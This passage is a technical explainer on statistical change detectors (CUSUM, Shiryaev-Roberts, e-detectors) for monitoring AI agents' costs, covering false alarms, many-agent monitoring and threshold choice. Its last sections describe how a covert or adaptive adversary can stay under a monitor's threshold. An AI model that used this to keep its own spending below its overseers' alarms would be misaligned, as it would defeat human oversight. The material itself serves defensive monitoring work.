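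One solution is to run several CUSUMs side by side and raise an alarm when any of them crosses its threshold. Each needs a higher threshold than it would alone, since their false alarms add up. If the invoice agent has one CUSUM with k = 0.163 and another with k = 0.5, and each allows one false alarm in 1,482 runs, the pair allows about one in 741 at worst. By Siegmund's formula, the mean delay is then at most 65 runs for a 10% rise and 14 for a 30% rise. Compared with the single CUSUM with k = 0.5, the pair is 15 runs faster on the 10% rise and at most two runs slower on the 30% rise. It requires one more addition per run. Many factories run a Shewhart chart alongside a CUSUM for the same reason, to catch both sudden surges and small lasting rises.

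The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) tests every size of rise as well as every change point. For normal data, the best-fitting size is the average of the m runs since the supposed change, and the evidence is the square of their sum divided by 2m. For the ten runs above, a change at run 5 gives 8.56²/12 = 6.1, more than any other starting point. The estimated rise is again 52%.

This flexibility requires a higher threshold than a CUSUM tuned to the right size, because trying so many explanations makes a good fit by chance more likely. It also requires more computation. Xie and colleagues note that the GLR statistic generally has no simple update rule, so the work per observation grows with the length of the history. The usual remedy is to consider only change points within a recent window, but the window must be long enough to detect the smallest rise that matters. For a 10% rise, that means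 well over a hundred runs. Other methods discard starting points that can never again give the best fit. For an agent that finishes a run every few minutes, even 10,000 comparisons per run would be negligible, but the computation matters for a provider that monitors every step of many thousands of agents.

### When the data are not normal

The thresholds so far assume that log costs follow a normal distribution, and whether that assumption is safe depends on the most expensive runs. Log costs might instead follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard model of data with occasional extreme values. If that distribution is scaled to the same standard deviation, a healthy run exceeds the three-sigma limit with probability 0.0069, and the mean time to false alarm falls from 741 runs to 144.

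Failed runs can have a similar effect. If 2% of the invoice agent's runs fail, and the typical failed run costs $2.41, half of the failures will set off the Shewhart chart. These failures and the rare expensive successes together produce a false alarm about every 88 runs. A single run above about $4.70 also sets off CUSUM, because it takes the sum from zero past the threshold. Such a run may deserve attention, but one outlier is weak evidence of a lasting change.

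The simplest remedy is to limit how much one run can contribute. If the monitor treats every xₜ above 3 as 3, one run can add at most 2.5 to the sum, and an alarm takes at least two runs. An EWMA with a small λ gives some protection without this limit, because it averages over many runs. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, a set of course notes, describes the EWMA as generally insensitive to the normality assumption for this reason. With either method, the operator can check the threshold by replaying healthy runs in random order many times and counting the alarms.

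Rank-based charts discard the exact sizes of observations. The chart in *Signed Sequential Rank CUSUMs* (2017) ranks each new observation's distance from the centre among all the distances so far, gives the rank a plus or minus sign depending on which side of the centre the observation is on, and feeds the result into an ordinary CUSUM. At run 7 in the table, xₜ was 2.37, the largest distance up to then, so it gets the highest rank, 7 out of 7, and would have received the same rank if the run had cost $2,000.

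A signed sequential rank CUSUM can use one set of thresholds for any symmetric distribution and keep the same mean time to false alarm. *Signed Sequential Rank CUSUMs* tests the method on normal data and on data from a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, with thresholds that guarantee a mean of 500 observations between false alarms in both cases. *Signed Sequential Rank Shiryaev-Roberts Schemes* (2019) applies the same idea to the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure.

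Using ranks slows the detection of small rises only slightly, because ranks lose only about 5% of the information in normally distributed data. It slows the detection of large rises more, because a catastrophic run scores no higher than any other run that is the most expensive so far. In standard units the highest possible score is about 1.73, so with k = 0.5 and h = 4.77 even a hundredfold surge would take four runs to detect. The symmetry requirement is a more serious problem for agents, because a cluster of expensive failures lies on only one side of the centre, and the guarantee then no longer holds. Ranking new runs against a stored sample of healthy ones avoids the need for symmetry, but the operator must have collected a large enough sample.

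### Betting against the baseline

A newer family of methods needs much weaker assumptions. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor as a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model of normal behaviour is wrong. The bets must be fair, meaning that the gambler cannot expect to gain while the model holds, so large winnings are evidence against the model.

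Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, adapted this idea to change points. An e-detector is a non-negative score. If nothing has changed, its expected value whenever the monitor stops is at most the expected number of observations by then. If the monitor alarms when the score reaches 741, the mean time to false alarm is therefore at least 741 observations. The argument is the one given above for Shiryaev-Roberts, which is itself an e-detector, but it works with any fair bet, not just a likelihood ratio.

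For the invoice agent, a fair bet needs only one assumption, that a healthy run costs no more than $1.04 on average, whatever the earlier runs cost. Before each run the gambler receives one new dollar and stakes everything. After the run, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by the cost divided by $1.04:

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁) × costₜ/1.04, with M₀ = 0.

The average multiplier is at most 1 while the agent is healthy. The monitor doesn't require knowing σ or assuming a normal distribution, and it uses dollar amounts rather than their logarithms.

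On the ten runs in the table, this score reaches only 61. At the same level of spending, it would need about seven more runs to pass 741, so the delay would be about 13 runs instead of six. Detection is slower because the assumption is weak. A distribution with a mean of $1.04 could produce many runs at $1.50 if it also produced some very cheap ones, so a series of $1.50 runs is not strong evidence. An operator willing to assume a known spread can use it in the bet and recover much of the speed.

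Shin and colleagues also define a CUSUM version, which uses the best starting point instead of the sum over all of them, but they warn that the guaranteed threshold may be very conservative for it. They therefore recommend the Shiryaev-Roberts version when the operator cannot calculate a tighter threshold. In the running example, with the normal likelihood ratio as the bet, a threshold of 741 corresponds to a CUSUM limit of ln 741 = 6.6 instead of 4.77, which increases the mean delay in detecting a 30% rise from 12 runs to about 16.

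E-detectors can also handle a rise of unknown size, because the average of several e-detectors is itself an e-detector. If four are tuned to different rises, their average is at least a quarter of the highest score, so the alarm sounds by the time that score reaches four times the usual threshold. For a 30% rise and normal data, this delays the alarm by at most three or four runs. The work per observation is proportional to the number of e-detectors averaged. Shin and colleagues also describe a version in which that number grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations.

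Their demonstration used basketball scores, which are whole numbers with a changing spread and fit no obvious model. They assumed only that the Cleveland Cavaliers' winning or losing margin would never exceed 80 points and that the weak team of 2011 lost by at least a point on average. With a threshold of 1,000 games, the score signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team. They also list bets for heavy-tailed data and for data in which an adversary has corrupted a fixed share of the observations. The latter could be relevant to an agent under attack, but they have not yet been shown to work on agents' costs.

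Unlike the methods above, the detector in Saha and Ramdas (2026), *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, needs no description of normal behaviour in advance. It computes a score against every baseline in a broad class and raises an alarm only when the smallest score passes the threshold, which means that no single unchanging distribution can explain the whole series. The detector has to learn what is normal from the runs before the change, so its guarantees of quick detection apply only to changes that follow a long stable period. It cannot distinguish an agent that has wasted money since its first run from a healthy agent whose work is expensive.

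### Correlated runs

A slow tool or an expired cache can raise resource use across a whole morning's runs, and CUSUM counts each of those runs as independent evidence of a change. Bourazas gives figures for a CUSUM designed to have 200 observations between false alarms. If neighbouring observations have a correlation of 0.5, so that each keeps half of the previous one's deviation from the mean, the number falls to 38. With a correlation of −0.5, where runs with high and low resource use tend to alternate, it rises to 743, and the chart detects real changes more slowly than necessary.

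The standard remedy is to predict each observation from the earlier ones and apply the CUSUM to the prediction errors, which are roughly independent. In the simplest case, the monitor uses xₜ − φxₜ₋₁, where φ (phi) is the correlation between neighbouring runs. Xie and colleagues describe the general form, which replaces each density in the likelihood ratio with the density given the earlier observations.

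This restores the false-alarm rate but makes detection slower. After a lasting rise, each prediction is based on a previous run whose cost has also risen, so it already includes part of the rise. With φ = 0.5, every prediction error after the first contains only half of it. The standard deviation of the errors is 0.87 times that of the original costs, so a 30% rise shifts the errors by 0.52 standard deviations instead of 0.90. By Siegmund's formula, the mean delay grows from 12 runs to about 33, or to about 27 if the operator retunes k. Most of the added delay is unavoidable because correlated runs contain less information than the same number of independent ones.

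Removing the cause of the correlation is better where the logs allow it. If cache misses produce the expensive mornings, the operator can monitor a second series in which every input token has the same price, cached or not. The clusters largely disappear from that series, but a rise in the agent's token use remains visible.

The problem is worse within a run, where each step depends on all the earlier ones. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that statisticians should treat a deployed model's interactions as one dependent process and look for a change in how each observation depends on the past. For a monitor that checks each step, this means predicting the next step's token count from the current length of the run's history and applying the CUSUM to the prediction error.

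E-detectors do not require independent runs, but correlation between runs can make them less sensitive. The bet on the invoice agent is fair only if the expected cost of the next healthy run is at most $1.04, even after an expensive run. If a healthy agent averages $1.30 a run on a slow morning, the operator must use $1.30 in the formula to keep the guarantee, and the detector will then miss most lasting rises of less than 25%.

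## False alarms against detection delay

In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden turned the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay into an exact problem, which Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in *Beyond boundaries*, a survey of his work. The operator sets a minimum, γ (gamma), for the mean time to false alarm. Among the detectors that meet this minimum, the best has the shortest worst-case mean delay.

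The worst case covers every possible change point and everything that may have happened before it. Lorden needed a rule like this because no detector has the shortest mean delay for all change points. CUSUM's mean delay is longest when its sum is zero at the change, since any higher sum is already closer to the threshold. The CUSUM delays in the previous section assumed a start at zero, so they are already worst-case delays.

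### What the best detector can achieve

Lorden proved that as γ grows, the shortest possible worst-case delay approaches

ln γ / I.

Here I is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution after the change differs from the baseline. If f₀ is the probability density before the change and f₁ the density after it, then

I = ∫ f₁(x) ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)] dx.

The quantity I is the average log-likelihood ratio of a run after the change, which measures the evidence from one run. For normal data, the log-likelihood ratio of a run is δ(xₜ − δ/2), and xₜ averages δ after the change, so I = δ²/2. For an invoice agent, I is 0.05 per run if costs rise by 10%, 0.40 if they rise by 30%, and 2.80 if they double.

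The easier half of the proof starts with a single test, which adds up the log-likelihood ratios from one particular run onward and stops if the total reaches ln γ. If the agent stays healthy, this test has at most a 1/γ chance of ever stopping. Lorden showed that if a new test starts at every run and the alarm sounds as soon as any test stops, the mean time to false alarm is at least γ. After a change, the test that started at the change point gains I per run on average, so it stops after about ln γ / I runs, and the alarm sounds no later than that. This collection of tests is CUSUM, which always uses the starting point that gives the highest total. The harder half of the proof shows that no detector can do better in the limit.

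The evidence required for an alarm grows with the logarithm of the mean time to false alarm, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds only ln 10, or 2.3. Gathering that extra evidence takes about six more runs for a 30% rise and less than one for a doubling. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, simulated a rise of half a standard deviation and plotted CUSUM's worst-case delay against the logarithm of the mean time to false alarm. The plot was a straight line with a slope of 1/I, as the theory predicts.

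Lorden's formula is less useful for predicting the delay itself. With γ = 741 and a 30% rise, it gives 16.5 runs instead of about 12 because it corresponds to the cautious threshold ln γ.

Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal for every γ, not just in the limit, if the operator sets the threshold so that the mean time to false alarm equals γ. Both theorems assume that the runs are independent, that the distributions before and after the change are known, and that the process switches abruptly from one to the other and stays there. They also assume that the change does not depend on γ, which excludes the adversary studied in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026). For the invoice agent, CUSUM with k = 0.5 is therefore optimal only against a 34% rise in cost, and only if log costs are independent and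 normally distributed.

Even then, CUSUM is optimal only by Lorden's measure, which Xie and colleagues call pessimistic. Halme and Koivunen compared CUSUM with Shiryaev-Roberts at an average of 1,000 observations between false alarms. CUSUM was faster at detecting changes at the very start, but Shiryaev-Roberts was faster for later changes. An operator who expects months of normal work before a fault might reasonably prefer Shiryaev-Roberts.

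### The chance of a false alarm

A mean time to false alarm of 741 runs may sound like a promise of 741 quiet runs, but false alarms often come much sooner. For most detectors the waiting time roughly follows an exponential distribution, as *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows for CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts. The chance of a false alarm within m runs is then about

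1 − e^(−m/741).

A healthy agent has a 12.6% chance of triggering a false alarm within 100 runs. Half of all healthy agents will have triggered one by run 514, and 63% by run 741.

These figures assume that a healthy process never changes, but real ones do. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) applied a detector to blood tests from heart-attack patients. The detector's mean time to false alarm was 180 measurements, which implies a 28% chance of an alarm within the first 60, but it raised an alarm for 39% of the patients who survived. With a stricter threshold, the predicted rate was 5% and the actual rate was 23%. The paper concludes that survivors' potassium levels change too, though by less. A healthy agent's resource use probably also drifts, so an operator should expect more alarms than the formula gives.

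Dependence between runs can also make the calculation wrong, but for a Shewhart chart the error is bounded. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) shows that if each healthy observation has at most a probability α of causing an alarm, the chance of a false alarm within m observations is at most mα, and the mean time to false alarm is at least 1/(2α) + 1/2. Both bounds hold however the observations depend on one another. For the invoice agent's three-sigma limit, this guarantees a mean of at least 371 runs. CUSUM has no such guarantee when runs are correlated.

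An operator might want a stronger guarantee, such as at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. No detector with a finite mean time to false alarm can provide this, because it is certain to raise one eventually. A detector that does provide it must require more evidence for later changes. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) describes one way to do this, which is to divide the 5% among all possible change points, with smaller shares for later ones. With the shares the paper suggests, a change at run ν needs an extra ln[ν(ν + 1)] units of evidence. At run 1,000 the total required is 16.8 units, compared with ln 741 = 6.6 for Shiryaev-Roberts, so a detector would take roughly 42 runs to detect a 30% rise instead of 16.

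Repeating an ordinary significance test gives neither kind of control. *Who Drifted* (Li, June 2026) measured the consequences for systems in which one language model, the judge, grades another's work. Because the judge's provider may update it without notice, Li had it regularly regrade a fixed set of items that people had already scored, and monitored the gap between its scores and theirs. Li describes the usual industry method as a rolling z-test, which compares the recent average gap with the baseline at the 5% level after every observation.

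Li ran each method on 60 streams of 1,200 items from each of two datasets, with no change in the judge. The rolling z-test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from the other. An anytime-valid test, a betting method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, had its limit set at 10% and raised one on 3% of the streams from each dataset.

When Li replaced the judge with a different version partway through the first dataset's streams, the anytime-valid test had a median delay of 498 items, compared with 130 for the z-test. However, the z-test had already raised an alarm before the change on 16 of the 60 streams. Li also tried the Page-Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, with a threshold calibrated on streams without changes. It kept false alarms to 8% and 3%, but it detected the new version on only 8% of the first dataset's streams, compared with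 97% for the anytime-valid test.

The data were evaluation scores, which have fixed upper and lower limits. Spending has no natural upper limit, and a few very expensive runs could make the same bets much less effective. The change always came at item 300, so the experiment does not show how much slower the anytime-valid test would be after a long healthy period. The z-test's false-alarm rate should still be high for spending, because it comes from repeating the test and not from the type of data.

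### A thousand agents

Suppose a company has 1,000 invoice agents that each complete 10 runs a day. If every agent has its own detector with a mean time to false alarm of 741 runs, and each detector restarts after an alarm, the company will get about 13 false alarms a day (10,000/741). Amazon Web Services recommends warnings at 2σ and critical alerts at 3σ in *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns*. Applying the 2σ limit to each run's log cost instead would produce about 230 false warnings a day.

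To have only one false alarm a week, it needs a mean time to false alarm of 70,000 runs. CUSUM's threshold rises from 4.77 to 9.30, and the Shewhart limit rises from $2.41 to $3.41 a run. The mean delays, in runs of the affected agent, become:

| Rise in cost | CUSUM, γ = 741 | CUSUM, γ = 70,000 | Shewhart, γ = 741 | Shewhart, γ = 70,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 560 | 267 | 17,600 |
| 30% | 12 | 23 | 57 | 2,000 |
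| 100% | 3.0 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 29 |

At γ = 70,000, CUSUM detects a doubling in cost about five times as fast as the Shewhart chart. CUSUM can reach the higher threshold by accumulating a little more evidence, while the Shewhart chart signals only when a single run is extraordinarily expensive. CUSUM is still slow to detect a 10% rise because k = 0.5 is tuned to larger increases.

Whether 13 false alarms a day are tolerable depends on how many real alarms there are. If each agent develops a fault about once in 1,000 runs, the company has 10 real faults a day. More than half of the alarms are then false at γ = 741, compared with about one in 70 at γ = 70,000. The expected share of false alarms among all alarms is called the false discovery rate, and a company with many agents may want to control it directly.

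Dandapanthula and Ramdas compare the agents' scores. Each agent has a Shiryaev-Roberts score or another e-detector. With K agents, the method finds the largest r for which the r highest scores are all at least K/(αr), and reports those r agents. The constant α sets how strict the method is. For 1,000 agents and α = 1/70, a single agent needs a score of 70,000 to be reported alone. Ten agents can be reported together if each scores at least 7,000, which they reach about six runs sooner after a 30% rise. While every agent is healthy, the mean time to the first report is still at least 70 rounds of runs, or one week.

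The method cannot keep the false discovery rate low forever. Even if all the agents are healthy, it will eventually make a report, and everything in that report will be false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore let the permitted rate grow with the time spent monitoring. With α = 1/70, the false discovery rate is at most 10/70, or 14%, for a report made within a day, and there is no useful limit after a week. Keeping the rate below 5% for the whole week requires scores of 1.4 million/r, which delays detection of a 30% rise by a further seven or eight runs and detection of a doubling by about one.

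If staff review the agents at a fixed hour each day, the method in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (Gandy and Lau, 2012) may be enough. It controls the false discovery rate at each fixed point in time. Its CUSUMs do not restart after an alarm and have an upper limit, so an agent that recovers can soon drop off the list of flagged agents. But the guarantee does not cover a report sent as soon as the first agent looks suspicious, because the data then determine when the report is sent.

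A fault in a shared tool is much easier to detect than one in a single agent. If runs are independent, the average log cost of 1,000 runs has a standard deviation of 0.293/√1,000, or 0.0093. A 10% rise in every agent's costs moves that average by about ten standard deviations after one run each. The company can also add up the agents' CUSUMs and raise an alarm when the total is too high, a method that Halme and Koivunen say works well even if the agents do not all change at the same time. Shared causes of normal variation, such as a slow provider, make the average less stable than this calculation suggests, but it is still worth monitoring because it may show that dozens of separate alarms have one cause.

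### From observations to money

Detection delay is only part of the time during which an agent wastes money. The current observation must finish and its data must arrive, the detector may need further observations, and someone must stop the agent after the alarm. The excess spend is this total time multiplied by the rate of loss.

The mean time to false alarm, γ, also needs converting from observations into hours or days. A detector that checks an agent once a minute with γ = 741 will raise a false alarm about every 12 hours. At the same rate of checking, one false alarm a month requires a γ of about 43,000.

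Cloud providers' anomaly detectors are slow because they depend on billing data. AWS Cost Anomaly Detection runs about three times a day on data that can be 24 hours old, so AWS warns that detection can take up to 24 hours. In November 2025, AWS improved the service to compare the latest 24 hours with the same hours on previous days, instead of comparing an unfinished day with complete ones (AWS, 2025). The service doesn't monitor charges for some third-party models, including Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon Bedrock. AWS tells customers to use its budget alerts for those charges.

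The edition of Microsoft Azure's *Identify anomalies and unexpected changes in cost* for its Chinese service describes a longer wait. Detection starts 36 hours after the end of each day, so a fault that begins just after midnight goes unexamined for 60 hours. According to Google Cloud's *View and manage cost anomalies*, Google uses near real-time estimates to show customers early anomalies in AI spending, but only as daily figures for each service. Google Cloud also offers spending caps, which it says take effect within minutes.

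The accounting agent that spent about $50,000 in under an hour was losing at least $830 a minute. At that rate the source of the data matters far more than the choice of detector. The table assumes that its surge was large enough to raise an alarm on the first observation, and that a person takes ten minutes to respond:

| Data and response | Wait for the observation | Reporting lag | Response | Excess spend |
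|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live call counts, automatic stop | 1 minute | none | none | $830 |
| Live call counts, a person responds | 1 minute | none | 10 minutes | $9,100 |
| Logs that arrive 5 minutes late, a person responds | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | $13,300 |
| Billing data that arrive a day late, a person responds | included in the lag | 24 hours | 10 minutes | $1.2 million, if the agent kept running |

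The delay in billing data matters much less for a slow leak. At 10 runs a day, an invoice agent with a 30% rise wastes only about $3 a day. CUSUM takes about 12 runs to detect the rise at γ = 741, and a day's reporting lag adds ten more. AWS recommends billing-level detection as a backstop for gradual increases that operational data do not reveal.

The rate of loss may also grow during the delay, for example if an agent's sub-agents keep starting others. Halme and Koivunen describe the engineer H. Vincent Poor's solution for losses that multiply by a constant factor β at each observation. The monitor adds ln β to each observation's log-likelihood ratio. With losses growing by 10% per run, this lowers the invoice agent's k from 0.5 to about 0.4, and the operator must raise the threshold to keep the same mean time to false alarm. Early detection matters more when losses grow, so the operator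 in effect tunes the detector to a smaller change.

### Choosing the threshold

Factories have long set control limits based on cost. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay use a 1986 model by Lorenzen and Vance that includes the costs of poor quality before and after a fault, investigating false alarms, repairs, and sampling. *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (2017) argues that the model's formula is wrong for charts with memory, such as CUSUM. For an agent, a simpler calculation is a reasonable starting point because logging another run costs almost nothing.

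Let F be the cost of a wrong stop, including the engineer's time and the interrupted work. Let M be the average number of healthy runs between real faults, and let c be the excess spend per run after a fault. The cost of errors per run is then approximately

F/ARL0 + c × delay/M,

where ARL0 is the mean time to false alarm. Raising h by 1 multiplies ARL0 by about 2.7 when k = 0.5, and adds 1/Δ runs to the delay, where Δ is the average gain in the CUSUM per run after the fault. The total cost is lowest when

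ARL0 ≈ F × M × Δ/c.

The matching threshold is h ≈ ln(ARL0/2) − 1.166.

Suppose that a wrong stop of the invoice agent costs $50 and that a fault raises its costs by 30% about once in 1,000 runs. Then c is $0.31 and Δ is 0.40, so the best mean time to false alarm is about 63,000 runs and h is 9.2. Here is how that compares with the earlier threshold:

| Threshold h | Cost of false alarms per run | Excess spend per run | Total |
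|---|---|---|---|
| 4.77 | 6.7 cents | 0.4 cents | 7.1 cents |
| 9.2 | 0.1 cents | 0.7 cents | 0.8 cents |

At the lower threshold, false alarms cost far more than the waste the alarms are meant to prevent. The best threshold barely depends on the size of the rise, because a larger rise wastes more per run but also produces evidence faster. If faults double the agent's costs instead, the best h is about 9.5. Reporting lag and response time do not affect the choice, since they add the same excess spend at every threshold.

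The value of a run matters more. If each run cost about $1,000 instead of $1, with F and M unchanged, the formula would give a target of roughly one false alarm every 63 runs. In practice F would probably be higher too, because a wrong stop could ruin a $1,000 run.

Operators will rarely know F or M precisely, but rough guesses are good enough. Overestimating either by a factor of ten raises h by only 2.3. For the invoice agent with a 30% rise, that delays the alarm by about six runs and adds less than $2 of waste per fault.

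## Slow escalation that stays under the thresholds

A fault can raise an agent's costs in one step, or so gradually that each run looks normal. Suppose the invoice agent adds to a notes file after each invoice and rereads the file before starting the next, so its typical cost rises by 1% a run. If nobody intervenes, a run will cost 2.7 times the original amount after 100 runs and 7.3 times after 200. Assume the operator keeps the baseline fixed, because one based on recent runs would rise with the costs.

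### A ramp of 1% a run

On the log-cost scale, 1% a run is a steady climb of ln 1.01/0.293, or 0.034σ a run. Call this slope β (beta). After t runs the average cost lies βt above the baseline, but CUSUM subtracts k from every run, so at first the sum has no tendency to grow. The average run reaches k after k/β runs, which is about 15 runs for k = 0.5. From then on the average gain per run is β, 2β, 3β and so on, and after m more runs the sum has gained about βm²/2. It reaches the threshold when βm²/2 = h, so the total delay is roughly

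k/β + √(2h/β).

With h = 4.77, that is about 31 runs. By then the typical run costs $1.36, which would still look normal for a single run, but the agent has wasted the cost of 5.5 ordinary runs.

The formula ignores chance, which usually brings the alarm forward. Knoth, in *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*, a manual page for a statistics package, lists published delays for a CUSUM with k = 0.5, h = 5.62 and about 1,730 observations between false alarms. The last two columns below apply those delays to the invoice agent:

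| Rise per run | In units of σ | Delay by the formula | Published mean delay | Cost above baseline by then | Excess spend, in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015% | 0.0005 | 1,150 | 412 | 6% | 13 |
| 0.15% | 0.005 | 147 | 99 | 16% | 7.5 |
| 0.3% | 0.01 | 83 | 62 | 20% | 6 |
| 1.5% | 0.05 | 25 | 22 | 37% | 4 |
| 3% | 0.1 | 16 | 15 | 54% | 4 |

The formula is close for fast ramps but greatly overestimates the delay for slow ones, because a chance cluster of high-usage runs tends to set off the alarm long before the average run reaches k. For the 1% ramp and the lower threshold of 4.77, the true mean delay is probably about 26 runs, and the waste is probably about what four ordinary runs use.

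Retuning the CUSUM changes the detection delay only slightly. In the same figures, with the false-alarm rate held constant, lowering k to 0.25 cuts the delay for a ramp of 0.01σ from 62 observations to 57, and raising it to 0.75 lengthens the delay to 69. For a ramp of 0.05σ, the delay is 22 or 23 observations at all three settings.

The type of chart matters more, though less than it does for a sudden rise. Two companion pages, Knoth's *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift* and *Compute ARLs of Shewhart control charts with and without runs rules*, give delays for charts with 465 observations between false alarms. To detect a drift of 0.032σ per observation, almost the slope of the 1% ramp, the EWMA takes 26 to 33 observations, depending on λ, and the Shewhart chart takes 44. Supplementary rules, such as an alarm when four of five consecutive points are high, reduce the Shewhart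 delay to between 34 and 38 observations. For a lasting 30% rise, the Shewhart chart took almost five times as long as CUSUM. The difference is smaller for a ramp because a ramp keeps growing, so even a chart without memory soon detects it.

The last column of the table shows that the slowest ramp wastes the most money before the alarm, even though its cost has risen by only 6%.

### An adversary that knows the false-alarm setting

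An accident is unlikely to produce exactly the rise that does the most damage, but an adversary could choose it. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) studies an adversary who knows γ, the operator's minimum for the mean time to false alarm, and uses it to choose the size of a lasting shift. The results limit what an operator can guarantee about the average loss before an alarm, whatever shift the adversary picks.

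They replace separate observations with a continuous stream of random noise (Brownian motion), to which the adversary adds a constant drift δ. The CUSUM score then slides up to its threshold instead of jumping past it, and exact formulas exist. If a is the threshold on the log-likelihood scale and the detector is tuned to the true δ, then

mean time to false alarm = (2/δ²) × (e^a − a − 1),

mean detection delay = (2/δ²) × (e^(−a) + a − 1).

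Siegmund's approximation takes the same form, apart from its correction for overshoot. To find the mean delay, the operator sets the first expression equal to γ, solves for a, and substitutes the result into the second. For γ = 10,000 and δ = 0.03, the first equation becomes e^a − a − 1 = 4.5, so a is about 2.02. The mean delay is 2,222 × 1.15, or about 2,560 runs.

What happens as γ grows depends on the product γδ²:

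| As γ grows, γδ² … | The mean delay approaches |
|---|---|
| grows without limit | 2 ln(γδ²)/δ² |
| settles at a positive constant | a fixed fraction of γ (56% if the constant is 1) |
| shrinks to zero | γ itself |

The detector still works when γδ² grows without limit, because the delay becomes a vanishing fraction of γ. In the other two cases, the delay grows in proportion to γ, and Ramtin and colleagues call the adversary covert. If γδ² shrinks to zero, an alarm comes no sooner than a false alarm would have, so it carries no information.

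A tiny shift can last a long time without doing much harm, so Ramtin and colleagues also calculate the total damage, which is the shift multiplied by the mean delay. Here are four shifts at γ = 10,000, converted to the invoice agent's costs:

| Shift δ | Rise in cost | Mean delay in runs | Total excess in σ | Excess spend, in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 605 | 61 | 18 |
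| 0.03 | 0.9% | 2,560 | 77 | 23 |
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 5,640 | 56 | 17 |

According to the formulas, total damage peaks at about 0.77√γ, when the shift is about 3.3/√γ, both in units of σ. The square root appears because the sum of the standardised log costs over γ healthy runs varies by about √γ through chance alone, and an excess of that size is hard to tell from noise.

In the worst case, the adversary takes only about $24 from an agent that has a well-tuned detector and spends about $2,700 over the same period. The loss scales with the price of a run, so an agent whose runs cost $1,000 each could lose about $23,000.

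A stricter limit on false alarms helps this adversary. Raising γ from 741 to 70,000 increases the damage from a sudden 34% rise only from 10σ to 19σ, because the detection delay depends on the logarithm of γ. But the most damage the adversary can do grows from 21σ to 203σ, because the detector needs more evidence before it raises an alarm and the adversary can choose a smaller shift that produces evidence more slowly.

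This changes the best threshold. If a wrong stop costs $50 and an attack of this kind begins once in 100,000 runs, the mean time to false alarm that minimizes cost is roughly 120,000 runs. For accidental 30% rises of the same frequency, it would be over 6 million runs.

These figures overstate the detector's performance, because the theory assumes that it is tuned to the shift the adversary has chosen. In practice the operator picks k before the adversary picks a shift. With k = 0.5 and γ = 10,000, a shift of 0.03σ leaves the CUSUM drifting downwards almost as fast as when the agent is healthy, and Siegmund's formula gives a mean delay of about 6,800 runs, compared with 2,560 for the tuned detector. The worst shift against this detector is about 0.08σ, a rise of 2.4% in cost, and it does 289σ of damage, nearly four times the tuned detector's worst case. The gap widens with γ, and at γ = 1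 million the worst-case damage with k = 0.5 is more than 20 times that with a tuned detector.

In 2026 Ramtin and colleagues extended the analysis to separate observations, such as an agent's runs. They prove that the overshoot past the threshold becomes negligible as the adversary's shift shrinks, so the continuous formulas hold in the limit, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence in place of δ²/2. They confirm the conditions for normal data and exponential data, a common model of waiting times. In both cases the largest total shift in the mean before detection is again of order √γ.

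The 2026 paper also covers an adversary that makes the data more variable instead of raising their mean. If the variance rises by a small fraction v, the divergence is about v²/4, compared with δ²/2 for a shift in the mean. More variable log costs raise the average bill, because expensive runs add more dollars than cheap ones save. But for the invoice agent, an equally detectable increase in spread adds only about a fifth as much money as a shift in the mean, so a shift in the mean is the operator's main concern.

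### Damage without any alarm

Both papers assume that the adversary chooses one distribution and keeps to it until the alarm. Engineers who protect industrial plants have also considered an adversary that adjusts to the detector's current score and never sets off an alarm. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues pointed out that the usual measures of accuracy are useless against this adversary, because it adapts when the operator lowers the threshold and the detection rate is zero at every setting.

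They propose plotting two other quantities against each other: the mean time between false alarms, and the greatest deviation that an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time, such as how far the attacker can lower the pH of water in a minute. The better of two detectors allows less damage at the same false-alarm rate.

Urbina and colleagues applied this measure to a room-sized water treatment plant built for experiments. In one stage, a pump doses the water with acid to hold its pH near 7, and water below pH 5 damages membranes and pipes. The detector compared each pH reading with a model's prediction. Some crude attacks were easy to catch, although a test without memory missed one in which the pump kept running after it was commanded to switch off. With a simple linear model of the plant, or the smaller of two nonlinear models, an attacker who stayed under the threshold could push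 the pH below 5 undetected in under three minutes. The larger nonlinear model predicted pH more accurately and lengthened this to more than five minutes, but none of the models prevented the damage indefinitely.

In another stage, the attacker reported a water level that rose more slowly than the real one, so that the tank would overflow once the two differed by 0.3 metres. Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks of about 40 minutes each, and counted false alarms over eight hours of normal operation. A test that judged each reading separately could prevent a spill only if its threshold was set where it produced a great many false alarms. A CUSUM could prevent a spill with about one false alarm every 170 minutes.

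CUSUM had the same advantage in data from a working American water utility with more than 100 controllers and in simulations of a power grid. The only exception was in the grid simulations, at settings so sensitive that they produced a false alarm every two or three seconds.

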